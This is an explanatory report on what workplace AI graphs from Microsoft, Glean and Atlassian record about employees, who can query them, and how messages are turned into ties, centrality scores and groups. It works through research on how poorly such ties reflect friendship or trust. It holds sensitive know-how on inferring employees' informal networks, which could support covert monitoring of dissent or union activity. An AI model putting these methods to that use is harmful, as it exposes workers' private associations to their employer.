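# What workplace AI graphs can reveal about employees' informal networks, dissent, union activity and plans to leave

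## What workplace graphs record and who can query them

A workplace graph is a stored network of an organisation's employees, documents, meetings and messages, with links that show who interacts with whom and with what. Software builds it from records of emails sent, meetings accepted and shared files edited. Companies that sell AI assistants for offices rely on such graphs because an assistant gives better answers when it can find the right colleague or the latest draft. The same records could also support guesses about things employees have not announced, such as who is about to resign, who is helping to organise a union, or whose opinion colleagues follow regardless of rank. What someone could guess depends first on what the graph holds and who may query it.

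Each item in a graph is called a node. Most of the interesting nodes in a workplace graph are people, but a spreadsheet or a meeting can also be a node. A tie is a link between two people, and its weight is the measured strength of their relationship. A crude weight would be the number of messages they exchange in a month.

Suppose Carla is a payroll clerk in a firm of 200. The organisation chart, which is the firm's formal structure, shows her reporting to the payroll manager, Ana, with nobody reporting to her. Carla has worked there for fifteen years and knows why the overtime rules are odd, so people in the warehouse, sales and personnel write to her before they write to Ana. Her tie to the warehouse supervisor might have a weight of forty messages a month, and her tie to Ana a weight of six. The firm's informal structure is who actually works with and trusts whom, and Carla is near the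 middle of it.

A graph captures only part of that informal structure because it counts contact, which is a poor measure of trust. Carla may write forty times a month to a supervisor she cannot stand. The graph would miss a friend she talks to only at the bus stop, even if that is the person she would tell about a job offer.

Organisational network analysis (ONA) measures an organisation's working relationships as a network. In the early 1930s the psychiatrist Jacob Moreno asked girls at a reform school in New York State whom they wanted to live with and drew their answers as points joined by lines, a method he called sociometry. Management researchers and consultants later asked office staff whom they went to for advice and whom they trusted. Such surveys take up staff time and go out of date, and employees know they are taking part. Digital records removed these constraints. In 2003 three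 researchers at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, Joshua Tyler, Dennis Wilkinson and Bernardo Huberman, identified informal groups among staff from the sender and recipient fields of their email. Commercial products followed, including Microsoft's Workplace Analytics. Microsoft's *Transferring from Workplace Analytics to the advanced insights app* covers the move to its successor, part of Viva Insights. The meaning of ONA also shifted, and Microsoft's definition, "a structured way to visualize how communications occur within the organization", does not mention trust.

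### What current systems store about people

Microsoft Graph holds an organisation's data from Microsoft 365, Microsoft's email, chat, calendar and document software, and lets other programs read it. Besides content, the data includes metadata on who communicates and collaborates with whom over time. According to Microsoft's *Use the people API to get information about the people most relevant*, a program can request a ranked list of the colleagues most relevant to a user, with a relevance score for each address, and one request can return a thousand names.

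Work IQ is the layer that turns this store into context for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and for agents, which are AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks. Microsoft tells developers that it includes skill profiles, important projects, collaboration frequency and "communication velocity", but gives no formula for any of these. Patton (2026), in *A closer look at Work IQ*, adds that it also includes whom people work with and for. Little of this is new in kind. Helm (2026), in *Work IQ Models Work for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, an independent analyst's report, describes Work IQ as the latest brand for analysing work patterns and relationships, a role previously filled by a service called Context IQ. He thinks generative AI could make it more useful than its predecessors.

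Work IQ also keeps a memory of each user. Explicit memory holds instructions the user writes and facts the user asks Copilot to save. Implicit memory holds lasting insights that, according to Patton, Copilot infers from the user's chat history. Microsoft's *The End of Starting Over* (2026) says it also covers working habits in Word, Outlook, Teams and other applications. Memory is on by default. Users can turn personalisation off and clear what Copilot has saved, and an administrator can turn personalisation off for everyone or for a chosen group.

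In November 2026 Microsoft added more of the formal structure. Microsoft's *Copilot that understands your organization* (2026) gives examples of what leaders and personnel staff can then ask, such as the headcount under a given executive, the ratio of managers to other staff, and who has experience with machine learning. A customer can therefore hold both Carla's place on the chart and the pattern of contact that departs from it. Microsoft sells all this as a way to make Copilot and agents faster and more accurate. It also sells access to outside developers, who pay by use. Microsoft's *Announcing the new Work IQ APIs* (2026) set 16 June 2026 for general release. Microsoft's *What's new in Work IQ at Ignite 2026* (2026) records that by November business customers of ChatGPT could connect Work IQ through a plugin.

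Glean sells search and AI assistance across all the applications a company uses. Its *Knowledge Graph* is built from data on content, people and activity. For each person it combines role, team, tenure and location, and it identifies close collaborators and recent projects. The activity data comes from Slack, Teams and a browser extension. The *Enterprise Graph* maps relationships among people, projects, teams and processes across the company, so that agents can follow how the company works. The *Personal Graph* covers activity down to single edits, replies and pings, and Glean infers from turnaround times what an employee treats as a priority. Carla never tells anyone whose requests she answers first, but her timestamps give a fair indication. Glean offers these features to employees as personalised search, help in deciding what to do next, and drafting in their own style.

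Atlassian makes Jira, which tracks tasks, and Confluence, which holds shared pages. Atlassian's *What is Teamwork Graph?* describes a common format for work items, documents, messages and users from Atlassian's own products and from Slack, Google Drive or GitHub. The graph can link a message to a project or show that several people worked on one document. Atlassian sells it for automation, search across tools, and recommendations, including recommended collaborators. The company says the graph contains more than 150 billion objects and relationships.

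In 2026 Atlassian opened the graph to outside agents, in a public test version. Developers can use a command-line tool with over 300 commands. Assistants such as ChatGPT can connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI programs to data and tools. Outside agents can read the graph and write to it, including by creating relationships, so a link need not come from anything two employees did. Atlassian has also launched a website where users can see whom they collaborate with most.

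These product descriptions advertise search, drafting, meeting preparation, workforce analysis and automation. They do not advertise spotting a resignation or a union drive, but a record of who writes to whom, how often and how fast can be queried for purposes beyond those advertised, and access control is the main barrier to doing so.

### Three ways to query the same data

When an employee asks Copilot to prepare for a meeting, it fetches emails, files and colleagues' names using that employee's permissions. In its account of using Work IQ internally, Microsoft says the system can show only what the user, or an agent identity acting for the user, already has permission to see. Glean restricts each person's activity data to that person and uses group patterns only when they cover several people. Microsoft also lets administrators set an organisation-wide limit on what agents can do, such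 as letting them read and create content but never delete it, and has separate permissions for reading (WorkIQ.Read) and acting (WorkIQ.Act).

A program can fetch a user's own ranked list of colleagues with that user's consent, but it needs an administrator's consent to fetch anyone else's. Even then, Microsoft shows only the colleagues with whom that person has a public relationship: a reporting line, a shared manager, or joint membership of a public group or mailing list with fewer than 30 people. The ranking counts only public contact, such as emails to the group. If Carla writes privately every day to a driver with whom she has no such link, a colleague who looks her up will not see the driver on her list.

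Safeguards of this kind work only if the underlying permissions are set correctly. Microsoft admits that Work IQ "exposes weaknesses where governance is inconsistent". It also encourages customers to keep data available. Microsoft's own staff hold meetings with AI features on and often record them, so that Work IQ can draw on what people said. If a team carelessly leaves a transcript open to the whole company, every employee's assistant can draw on it.

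An analyst, by contrast, sees the whole network at once. Viva Insights can export a person-to-person file with one row per pair of employees and scores for the tie between them. Microsoft's *Collaboration between individuals (person-to-person)* describes how the analyst picks a period (three months by default), chooses the scores, filters for the two groups of employees whose contact they want to examine, and adds attributes such as function, level and organisation. The exported file has codes in place of names, and the analyst can set the query to run again every month.

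According to Microsoft's *Access query results and modify existing queries*, only people with the Insights Analyst role can view and download query results, though every analyst in the organisation can view what other analysts have run. Microsoft sets no limit on the number of analysts and accumulates up to 27 months of history. Managers get only aggregated figures about their teams. An Insights Administrator handles the personnel file that supplies employee attributes, which includes email addresses, but does not get the analysis tools.

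Microsoft gives separate roles access to employees' names and to data on their behaviour, but this separation depends on staffing. The company allows one person to hold both roles, though it advises against this to prevent misuse or the linking of the two kinds of data outside the product. It also says that Viva Insights is not a tool for human-resource planning, but this is a statement of intent and does not restrict the use of data in a spreadsheet on an analyst's laptop.

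Analysts who want more than tie scores can use Microsoft Graph Data Connect, which copies Microsoft 365 data in bulk into the customer's own analysis systems. According to Microsoft, its first datasets included one-to-one, group and meeting chats, Outlook messages, calendars, and each person's manager and direct reports. Requests for the data go to the organisation's administrators for consent. Microsoft lists organisational network analysis among the service's uses and supplies a template that sets up the storage and processing for it. Neo4j, a database company that partners with Microsoft, uses the service to look for what Microsoft calls "hidden patterns of communication".

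Compliance staff start with named people and read what they have written. This work is called eDiscovery, which means finding documents that lawyers or investigators need. According to Microsoft's *Assign permissions in eDiscovery*, an eDiscovery Manager can search mailboxes, Teams and shared files, and preview and export the results, within cases that the manager has created. An eDiscovery Administrator can access every case in the organisation, and Microsoft advises customers to appoint few administrators. Customers can also assign these powers separately, so that one person can run searches and another can export the results. A further role allows its holder to open encrypted messages.

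These searches also cover Copilot. *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (Robbins, 2026) explains that Copilot's prompts and answers are stored in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, and its saved memories in another, as contact cards. Deleting a conversation does not delete a memory saved from it. If an employee asks Copilot to polish a resignation letter, compliance staff can find the request under the employee's name without any network analysis.

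Administrators who assign the roles have more power than the people who hold them. A Microsoft 365 Global Administrator automatically inherits the Insights Administrator role, and members of the Organization Management group can grant eDiscovery rights. This is one reason stolen administrator accounts are so valuable to attackers.

### Four grades of evidence

The evidence for claims about what employers learn from workplace graphs varies widely, so this report sorts the claims into four grades. A documented function is something a vendor's own documentation says a product does, such as the person-to-person export. Documentation is good evidence of which features exist but weak evidence of how well they work, and it is no evidence that any employer has used them on a particular employee.

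A research result is a finding reached by a method others can inspect. For example, a study might find that email patterns at one company differed between people who later resigned and people who stayed. This would show that researchers could infer from that company's data who was likely to resign. Separate evidence is needed to show that any product makes this inference, or that it would hold at a firm with different habits.

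A use is documented when the employer's own account, an official finding or published internal documents show what a particular employer did. One example is Microsoft's description of running Work IQ on its own workforce. Microsoft held no launch event for employees and changed nothing in the applications they saw, but it reports that Copilot's answers improved. This documents only the use of Work IQ to improve answers. Microsoft also names customers of Data Connect, including the insurer Seguros SURA, which it credits with using the service to reduce human-resources risk. A seller's one-line summary of a customer's project is weak evidence of what the customer did with individual employees.

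An allegation is a claim against an employer, for example in a union's complaint or a lawsuit, that the employer disputes or that no court or agency has yet decided. It may be true, and if the practice is covert, outsiders may never get more than an allegation. A matching product feature does not raise its grade, because being able to export a network is not evidence that the employer did.

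## How messages and meetings are turned into measured relationships

A log of office communication lists events, such as an employee emailing the warehouse supervisor at 9:14 or eleven people accepting a meeting. "You don't get to directly observe relationships, you get to observe communication events," Jake Hofman, a researcher at Yahoo, said in MIT Technology Review's *Can Social Networks Be Generated Automatically?* (2010). An analyst or a vendor has to decide which events to count and how much contact makes a tie. Any guess about who leads a team or who is about to leave depends on those decisions.

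### From a log to a network

Microsoft's Workplace Analytics used few raw fields, which Edge, Larson and colleagues (2020) list in *Workgroup Mapping*. For an email, it used the sender, the recipient and the time. For a meeting, it used the organiser, the invitees, the scheduled time and place, and whether each invitee accepted. It did not use the text of messages.

Suppose Carla's firm wants to map its employees' network over a thirteen-week quarter. The analyst first chooses which events to count, say emails and meetings, and then needs a common unit for them. *Introduction to Organizational Network Analysis with vivainsights in R* (Kasper and Chan, 2023), a guide to Microsoft's free analysis software, uses time spent collaborating. Each message must therefore be assigned a length, assumed here to be three minutes. Carla's 70 messages to the supervisor then count as 3.5 hours, and his 50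 messages to her count as 2.5 hours.

Carla also sits in a weekly one-hour staff meeting with 29 other people. Counted in full, that meeting gives her 13 hours a quarter with each of them, more than three times her contact with the supervisor in either direction. One remedy is to divide the meeting's length by the number of other attendees. Each pair then gets 13/29, or about 0.45 hours for the quarter, which is less than a single half-hour one-to-one. Researchers treat mass email in a similar way. Quintane and Kleinbaum (2011), in *Matter Over Mind?*, excluded messages with more than four recipients and still kept over 93% of the email in their sample, though they acknowledge that the cutoff is arbitrary.

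The analyst then counts only contact that goes both ways. The head office sends Carla a newsletter every week and she never answers, so it should not count as a tie. A common method is to take the geometric mean, which is the square root of the hours in one direction multiplied by the hours in the other. For Carla and the supervisor it is √(3.5 × 2.5), or about 3.0 hours. For the newsletter it is zero, because the hours in one direction are zero.

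Quintane and Kleinbaum also chose a three-month window, reasoning that a short one misses people who talk regularly but infrequently and a long one keeps relationships that have ended. Matthews, DeWan and Rula (2013), in *Methods for Inferring Health-Related Social Networks among Coworkers from Online Communication Patterns*, added email to a company's network one week at a time and found that the network changed little after about 16 weeks.

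The analyst can now add up the weights for each pair. Carla and the supervisor total 3.0 hours. Carla and her manager, Ana, total 1.4 hours: 0.45 for 18 messages (nine from each), 0.5 for a half-hour meeting alone and 0.45 for the staff meeting. Carla totals 0.45 hours with each of the other 28 people in the staff meeting, whom she never writes to.

The last step is to set a threshold, the minimum weight that counts as a tie. From the same log, Carla has two ties at a threshold of one hour and thirty at 0.4 hours, 28 of them with people she has only sat in meetings with. At two hours, she loses the tie to her manager.

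Microsoft's analysts also set a minimum level of contact in *Toward resilience*, an article about how organisations adapt to crises. They counted a connection only if one employee's emails, calls, meetings and instant messages to another passed a baseline in a given month.

### How much the threshold matters

De Choudhury, Mason and colleagues (2010), in *Inferring Relevant Social Networks from Interpersonal Communication*, measured the effect on two collections of email. One covered 19,817 people at a large American university over two years. The other came from Enron, the energy company whose internal email became public after a federal investigation. The researchers gave each pair a yearly rate of reciprocated email, using the geometric mean, and rebuilt the network at higher and higher minimum rates. The university's network changed as follows, leaving out people with no ties left:

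| Minimum reciprocated emails a year | Average contacts per person | Average number of people within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39.3 | 1,845 |
| 5 | 25.3 | 956 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 78 |
| 15 | 2.7 | 16 |

Earlier published studies had used thresholds of 0.5, 5 and 15, so an analyst could have cited precedent for any of the three. Raising the threshold tended to remove links between tight groups before links within them, so a strict threshold may delete the ties that show who connects one department to another.

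De Choudhury and colleagues then tested which network was most useful for predicting people's status (student, faculty, staff), their gender, their school within the university, and how much email they would send next. Predictions were best when two people counted as connected only if they exchanged at least 5 to 10 or so reciprocated emails a year. They were up to 30% better than when the researchers kept every pair that had ever exchanged a message. The same range worked for predicting job title and future email at Enron. The researchers could not explain why the results matched at two such different organisations, and they say it may be coincidence. They suspect that the prediction tasks resemble one another because all of them rely on homophily, the tendency of connected people to be alike.

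The thresholds that worked best for guessing status or gender are too low for identifying friends. When Matthews and colleagues looked for the threshold that best matched employees' own lists of confidants and companions, they got more than two emails a week between a pair. If the two people write equally often, that is about 50 a year in each direction, at least five times the rate used for status or gender. A log therefore has no single correct network, and someone who wants to guess job titles should build a different one from someone who wants to find friends.

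### Strong and diverse ties in Viva Insights

Microsoft's Viva Insights calculates ties for its customers. It starts with pairs of people who have each contacted the other in the last four weeks, based on emails, meetings, and Teams calls and chats. It classes a pair's connection as a strong tie if they have many contacts in common and a diverse tie if they have few.

*Organizational network analysis* (2024), a Microsoft e-book for executives, shows how the scores are calculated, using an example network of eight people, A to H. To score the tie between A and B, the software uses the time A gives to B (24 hours), the time A gives to their shared contacts (10 hours), and the time B gives to those contacts (28 hours). The score is the geometric mean of the three, the cube root of 24 × 10 × 28, or 18.9. The software then ranks A's contacts, counting B (18.9) and C (15.1) as strong ties and D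 (7.6) as moderate.

G and H score zero, although A spends 25 hours on G, more than on anyone else in the network. The score is a product, and one of its factors is zero because A and G have no contacts in common. A "strong" tie here means that two people belong to the same working circle. If Carla's closest friend is a driver whom nobody else in the office deals with, their friendship scores zero however often they write to each other.

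The diverse tie score estimates how much A might hear that C would not. To score A from C's side, the software takes all the time A spends with contacts (72 hours) and subtracts the time A spends with people C also knows (24 hours) and with C (8 hours), which leaves 40. Because the time A and C spend together is subtracted, once the pair have passed the test of reciprocity, the score describes how widely A moves outside C's circle and hardly describes their relationship. The strong and diverse tie scores are independent, so a tie can be both strong and diverse, as the one between A and C is in Microsoft's example.

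In an exported file, Microsoft also codes each pair's type as 0 for not strong, 1 for strong and 2 for in between. An analyst who sorts that column from high to low will therefore put the intermediate ties above the strong ones. Customers can also adjust some of the rules behind the metrics, so the same score may mean different things at two firms. Kasper and Chan add that a different date range or population can change the result, and advise analysts to test a hypothesis on several versions of the data before drawing the network.

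Microsoft's figure for meeting hours counts meetings scheduled in Outlook whether or not the person joins. According to Microsoft's *Glossary for advanced analysis*, someone who declines neither of two overlapping invitations, one from 2:00 to 3:00 and one from 2:30 to 3:30, is counted as having 1.5 hours of meetings. If the tie scores use the same rule, a weekly call that two people both skip without declining will still raise their score.

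### Checking logged ties against what people report

Microsoft's e-book reports no comparison of these scores with employees' own accounts of their relationships. Academic researchers have made such comparisons for email.

Wuchty and Uzzi (2011), in *Human Communication Dynamics in Digital Footsteps*, had six months of internal email from a professional services firm and a survey of all 31 managers in one of its regional offices. Each manager could name up to nine contacts at the firm and label them as professional contacts, mentors or friends. The average was 4.8. The researchers tried several ways of turning email into ties and checked each one against the survey. Among 31 people there are 465 possible pairs, and 4.8 contacts each implies about 74 real ties, which is enough to work out roughly how often each rule was right:

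| Rule for calling a pair tied | Reported ties found | Other pairs wrongly linked | Approximate right and wrong links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email relative to each person's busiest contact | 75.3% | 12.2% | 56 right, 48 wrong |
| Total volume | 76.7% | 18.2% | 57 right, 71 wrong |
| Geometric mean, best threshold | 83.6% | 22.7% | 62 right, 89 wrong |
| Geometric mean of at least 1, from an earlier study | 97.3% | 68.8% | 72 right, 269 wrong |

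The rules do reasonably well in the middle columns but worse in the last one, because most pairs of colleagues have no tie, and a small error rate over many pairs produces many errors. Even the best rule was wrong nearly half the time it identified a tie. The rule from the 2003 Hewlett-Packard email study (at least 30 messages, with five or more in each direction) did about as well as the one in the third row. These results all come from one small office, and the researchers tuned the best thresholds on the same office's survey, although the results held up when they tuned on half the data and tested on the rest.

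Matthews and colleagues ran a much larger test, and one closer to the question of friendship. Their company was Healthways, a health-care firm with 2,468 employees, of whom 1,159 answered the survey. It asked which colleagues they spent free time with, would discuss personal matters with, would ask for health advice, and would join in an outside activity. The researchers set these answers against five months of email and tried three methods:

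- A simple cut-off of more than two emails a week recovered 45% of the ties that people had reported.
- Taking each person's 13 most frequent correspondents recovered 54%.
- A statistical model with nine measures, including message size, shared contacts and how one-sided the exchange was, also recovered 54%.

Between a fifth and a third of the ties each method found in the email were true, meaning that at least one of the two people had named the other. The model's extra sophistication improved the results very little.

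Quintane and Kleinbaum got a similar result with an easier question. They asked office staff at a childcare agency near New York only whom they interacted with for work, then compared 23 people's answers with three months of their email. The two networks had a correlation of 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match, and at most 0.50 when the researchers accounted for the strength of ties. The average person had 7.3 contacts in the email data and 4.6 in the survey.

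When the survey and the email log disagree, the survey may be the one that is wrong. Quintane and Kleinbaum found that people overstate their ties to high-status colleagues and understate their ties to those who sit far away or work in another group. Some of the "false" ties in these studies are surely real contacts that people forgot or thought too dull to list. The email log is the better record of who communicated, but the survey is better for what the contact meant, and Quintane and Kleinbaum recommend it for trust, friendship, advice and influence.

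An email network that is poor at identifying friends can still predict other things about employees. Healthways also gave Activate Networks, where two of the three researchers worked, employees' body mass index from voluntary annual screenings along with the email logs, with codes in place of names. Colleagues linked by email tended to have similar body mass indexes. The network of each person's 13 most frequent correspondents predicted body mass index about as well as the survey of friends and confidants did. The researchers could not tell whether colleagues influenced one another, chose similar people to write to, or shared surroundings that affected them all, but the prediction does not depend on knowing the cause.

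All four of these studies used only email, and they appeared before Microsoft launched Teams in 2017. Chat is quicker and more casual than email, so it may reflect friendships more closely. It may also just carry more of the same work traffic, and these studies can't show which is true.

### Why frequent contact is weak evidence of friendship or trust

Most contact at work happens because the work requires it. Quintane and Kleinbaum give the example of administrative assistants, whom many professionals write to all day. Anyone who treats frequent contact as closeness will conclude that these are the strongest relationships in the building, but the professionals themselves might say the messages have no social meaning. Carla writes to the warehouse supervisor because he sends her the overtime sheets. If the firm gave that job to someone else, the tie could disappear within a month, even if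 Carla and the supervisor thought no differently of each other.

Reciprocity is weaker evidence of a relationship in email than in a private survey. When two people name each other in a survey, neither knows what the other wrote, so the match suggests that both recognize the relationship. But in most offices it is rude not to answer an email, so a reply may show only good manners.

Wuchty and Uzzi report that friends exchanged less email in total than professional contacts did, and less than pairs who had not named each other at all. However, friendships made up only a fifth of the ties in the survey, so the low total suggests, but does not show, that a typical pair of friends writes less than a typical pair of colleagues.

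Adding reply times, which current assistants collect, to the same study's method for finding ties made little difference to its accuracy. Friends answered each other in 6.8 hours on average, professional contacts in 10.8, and pairs who had not named each other in 49.2. But when the researchers scattered the same emails at random through time, the averages were 6.5, 12.2 and 71.1 hours. Most of the gap remained, so it can't be mainly due to people hurrying to answer their friends. Wuchty and Uzzi still think quick replies help to separate friends from professional contacts once the ties are known. They saw a similar pattern among business students, whom they had sorted into friends and classmates by shared clubs and courses.

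### What the logs leave out

Speech is the largest gap in these records. Quintane and Kleinbaum chose their agency because its staff sat behind closed doors on two floors and sent each other documents all day, which made email a fair stand-in for overall contact. Even there, most pairs who worked together used both email and conversation. Quintane and Kleinbaum cite earlier research in which email followed much the same pattern as phone calls and face-to-face meetings, at least in some organisations. Email is a less reliable measure of contact in an open-plan office, and even less so in a warehouse.

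The second gap is messages sent through private channels. Management at the agency believed that all internal traffic went through the company's system, but said that many employees used outside accounts for personal messages. People have the most reason to use their own phones for the conversations that would reveal most about a friendship, a job offer or a grievance. The missing ties are therefore not a random sample, and collecting more months of company email will not recover them.

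Some employees barely appear in the data. Microsoft's glossary defines an active employee as one who has sent at least one email or instant message in the period, which a driver or a cleaner may never do. Licences also affect which ties are measured. Microsoft's *Updates in computation of network metrics and cross-collaboration metrics in Viva Insights* (November 2024) announced a change to better identify connections between licensed and unlicensed employees, and warned customers to expect small changes in their figures. At Carla's firm, the office staff would have dense, well-measured ties, but the warehouse crew, who talk in person all day, might show up only where one of them had emailed payroll.

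## Finding informal leaders, go-betweens and groups

With a list of ties, an analyst can use standard formulas and free software to score each person's position in the network and split the network into groups. Interpreting a high score is harder. An informal leader is someone colleagues listen to or rely on, whatever their formal rank, and no log records who listens to whom. Employers do look for such people (Amazon's instruction to do so is covered under union organising), so it matters how well a score identifies them.

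### Scoring a person's position

A centrality score describes a person's position in a network. The simplest one, degree, is the number of ties a person has. If Aᵢⱼ is 1 when people i and j have a tie and 0 when they don't, the degree of person i is kᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ. An analyst can add up the weights of the ties to measure how much contact a person has rather than how many contacts.

Betweenness measures how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. For each pair of people s and t, let σₛₜ be the number of shortest paths between them and σₛₜ(i) the number that pass through i. The betweenness of i is B(i) = Σ σₛₜ(i)/σₛₜ, summed over every pair that doesn't include i. A high value suggests that i is a go-between who connects colleagues with no other short route to each other.

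Eigenvector centrality gives more credit for ties to people who are well connected: xᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ. Each score depends on other scores, so a computer can find them by repetition. It gives everyone a score of 1, replaces each score with the sum of that person's contacts' scores, divides all the scores by a common factor, and repeats until they settle. The factor at that point is λ. Google's first ranking of web pages used the same principle.

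### A network of seven people

In another example, seven people work at a different firm from Carla's. Ana, Ben and Cara all have ties to one another, and so do Dev, Eli and Fay. Gus has one tie to Cara and one to Dev, for eight ties in all.

Gus has three people on each side of him, and the only shortest path between each of the nine pairs on opposite sides runs through him, so his betweenness is 9. Cara lies between Ana and Ben on one side and Gus, Dev, Eli and Fay on the other, so hers is 2 × 4 = 8, and Dev's is 8 for the same reason. Ana's is 0 because nobody needs to go through her to reach anyone.

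| Person | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality (highest = 1) | Betweenness without the Cara–Gus tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gus | 2 | 9 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Cara | 3 | 8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Dev | 3 | 8 | 1.00 | 2 |
| Ana, Ben, Eli, Fay | 2 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |

Gus has the same degree as Ana, but his betweenness of 9 is the highest in the firm. He would have that score whether he is the one person both sides trust or just forwards a spreadsheet from Cara to Dev every Friday.

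The last column shows how one missing tie can change the scores of people it didn't connect. Here Cara and Gus speak only by phone, so the log has no tie between them. Gus's betweenness falls from 9 to 0, and Dev becomes the top go-between although Dev's own ties haven't changed. Ana and Ben also keep all their ties, but their eigenvector scores drop to 0 because, when a network splits into separate pieces, the formula puts all its weight on one of them, in this case Dev's.

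### How software finds groups

Community detection splits a network into groups with many ties inside them and few between them. Many of the algorithms look for the split with the highest modularity, which is the share of ties that fall inside groups minus the share expected if each person had the same number of ties but formed them at random. If m is the number of ties in the network, L the number inside a group and D the sum of its members' degrees (the number of ties each member has), then modularity is Q = Σ [L/m − (D/2m)²], summed over the groups.

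If Ana, Ben and Cara form one group and the other four people form another, the first group has three of the eight ties inside it and degrees that add up to 7, so it contributes 3/8 − (7/16)², or 0.184. The second has four ties inside it and degrees that add up to 9, and contributes the same amount. The total is about 0.37. A single group of all seven people would score 0.

A large company can be split in too many ways to check them all, so the Louvain algorithm builds groups gradually. It starts with each person in a separate group, then moves people one at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most. When no move raises Q, it treats each group as a single node and repeats the process. Louvain sometimes produces groups containing parts that have no links between them, so the Leiden algorithm, published in 2019, re-examines each group and can break it up before treating the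 groups as nodes.

Go-betweens are hard to assign to a group with these methods. Suppose the software has grouped the two trios and left Gus on his own, which gives a Q of 0.352. Moving him into either group raises Q to 0.367, so the group he ends up in depends on the order in which the software processes people, or on a random number. If the log misses the tie between Cara and Gus, Q rises to 0.49, and the firm looks more divided than it is.

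Email networks divide clearly into groups. Zuzul, Pahnke and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Silos*, used the Leiden algorithm to find groups in email from 4,361 organisations. Half of the organisations had a modularity score, which measures how clearly a network divides into groups, between 0.64 and 0.77. Much of this grouping follows the organisation chart. Josephs, Peng and Crawford (2022), in *Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy*, found that 9.1% of pairs in the same Microsoft team exchanged an email in a given month, against 0.2% of pairs in different teams.

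Groups that cut across the organization chart are more informative about informal structure than groups that follow it. Edge and colleagues at Microsoft measure how far a group cuts across the chart with a score they call freedom. They count the group's members, the people on the reporting lines that join them, and the peers of all those people except the one at the top. Freedom is 1 minus the ratio of the group's size to that count. A group made up of a manager and all of her direct reports scores 0. Two friends in different teams of four, whose two managers share a boss, score 1 − 2/11, or 0.82.

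A split with high modularity may still mean little to the people in it. The Hewlett-Packard team that found groups in staff email in 2003 checked its results on a small scale by interviewing several employees about the group the software had placed them in, according to *Organization Mining Using Online Social Networks* (2013).

### What Microsoft's package returns

Microsoft publishes these calculations in vivainsights, a free package for the statistics language R. One of its functions takes the person-to-person export from Viva Insights, so an analyst who already has that export can run the calculations with one command. According to Microsoft's reference page, the function finds groups with the Louvain or Leiden method and returns a table with one row per person, listing their code, department, group number and five centrality scores, including degree, betweenness and eigenvector centrality.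 In the page's example, which uses simulated staff, two people have ten ties each, but one has a betweenness of 180 and the other 38.

In their guide to the package, Kasper and Chan list "Identifying influencers" among its uses. They suggest that employers reduce the load on central collaborators, prevent them from leaving and make better use of "top talent". They define eigenvector centrality as a measure of the influence a node has on a network. This defines influence by position in the network, so a person can score highly even if no colleague takes their advice.

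The groups an algorithm finds depend heavily on its settings. In an example on Microsoft's reference page, which runs Leiden on 100 simulated employees without adjusting its settings, no two people from the same department end up in the same group. Kasper and Chan set the resolution, which controls the size of the groups, to 0.1, and their 50 simulated employees fall into three groups. They also list nine algorithms, so an analyst who expects to find a clique can keep changing the algorithm or its settings until one appears.

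All this is a documented function, with no evidence that any customer has used it to pick out informal leaders.

### Rebuilding the organisation chart from email

Researchers seldom have a list of a company's informal leaders to test against, so they have mostly tested whether email reveals the formal ones. In *Email as Spectroscopy*, Hewlett-Packard researchers drew their laboratory's email network with a method that places people who write to each other close together. The method used no information about rank, yet managers tended to land in the centre. In a follow-up, *Information Dynamics in the Networked World*, the pattern held on average, but one cluster of six fairly senior people sat far from the centre.

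Nurek and Michalski (2020), in *Combining Machine Learning and Social Network Analysis to Reveal the Organizational Structures*, tried to sort employees into levels of the company hierarchy. They used nine months of email among 154 office staff at a Polish manufacturer (12 top managers, 8 middle managers and 134 others) and Enron email for 130 people whose job titles earlier researchers had pieced together. For each person they calculated centrality scores and measures of habit, such as working at weekends and how much the person's contacts changed from month to month. They then trained four standard types of classifier on the known levels. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine the share of people assigned to a level who belong there with the share of the level's members who were found. A perfect score is 1. They averaged the scores over the levels, so each level counts equally regardless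 of its size.

| Company | Task | Random labels | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish manufacturer | Managers or others | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Polish manufacturer | Top managers, middle managers or others | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Enron | Managers or others | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Enron | Top managers, middle managers or others | 0.33 | 0.64 |

The classifiers clearly learned something, though they were poor at telling middle managers from top ones. The figures are probably a little too high, because each is the best of 180 combinations of algorithm and settings, and because the researchers calculated the network scores on everybody before setting some people aside for testing, a weakness they acknowledge. Eigenvector centrality, the score that Microsoft's guide equates with influence, was always the least useful input.

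Phone records can also reveal rank. In *Inferring Social Status and Rich Club Effects in Enterprise Communication Networks*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2015) analysed two months of calls and texts among 50 managers and 182 subordinates at an Asian telecommunications company. Their model classified 85% of people correctly from calls and 93% from texts. Labelling everyone a subordinate would be right for 78% of them, and three of the four other models tested on the calls scored below that. The study's Enron network had 155 managers among 22,477 people, so labelling everyone a subordinate would be right 99.3% of the time. High accuracy there would not show that a model could identify managers unless the test included a much larger share of them.

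The same researchers also ranked people by how well they linked colleagues who were not otherwise connected. Among the top 0.7% at Enron, 43% were managers. Managers were about sixty times as common among these go-betweens as in the whole network, though most of the go-betweens were not managers. Part of this difference may come from how the emails were collected. The collection consists of about 150 mailboxes, mostly from senior staff, so anyone else appears only in messages that a mailbox owner sent or received. Someone on whom a whole floor relied would look marginal if the collection included no mailboxes from that floor.

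Josephs and colleagues avoided this problem by using data from Microsoft itself, which showed how many emails 241,718 employees exchanged with one another in May 2019 and who reported to whom. People closer to the chief executive had more contacts on average and exchanged more email. They also got answers more often than they gave them.

Josephs and colleagues then tried to rebuild the reporting tree of 72 teams. They tested two published methods against a deliberately naive baseline that joins everyone in a team through the pairs who email each other least. Neither method consistently beat it. Joining people through the pairs who email each other most did better than both methods. Senior people do tend to be more central, but across a company this size the tendency was too weak for the published methods to recover who reports to whom.

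Recent work also uses graph neural networks, which build a numerical profile of each person by repeatedly combining it with the profiles of their contacts. *Multi-View Graph Convolution Network for Internal Talent Recommendation Based on Enterprise Emails* (2025) uses one to six months of email among 1,518 employees of a mid-sized company to find replacements for employees who leave. In 40.9% of the tests, the model's top 100 suggestions included a colleague with the same type of job and the same role, compared with 7.4% for a simple formula.

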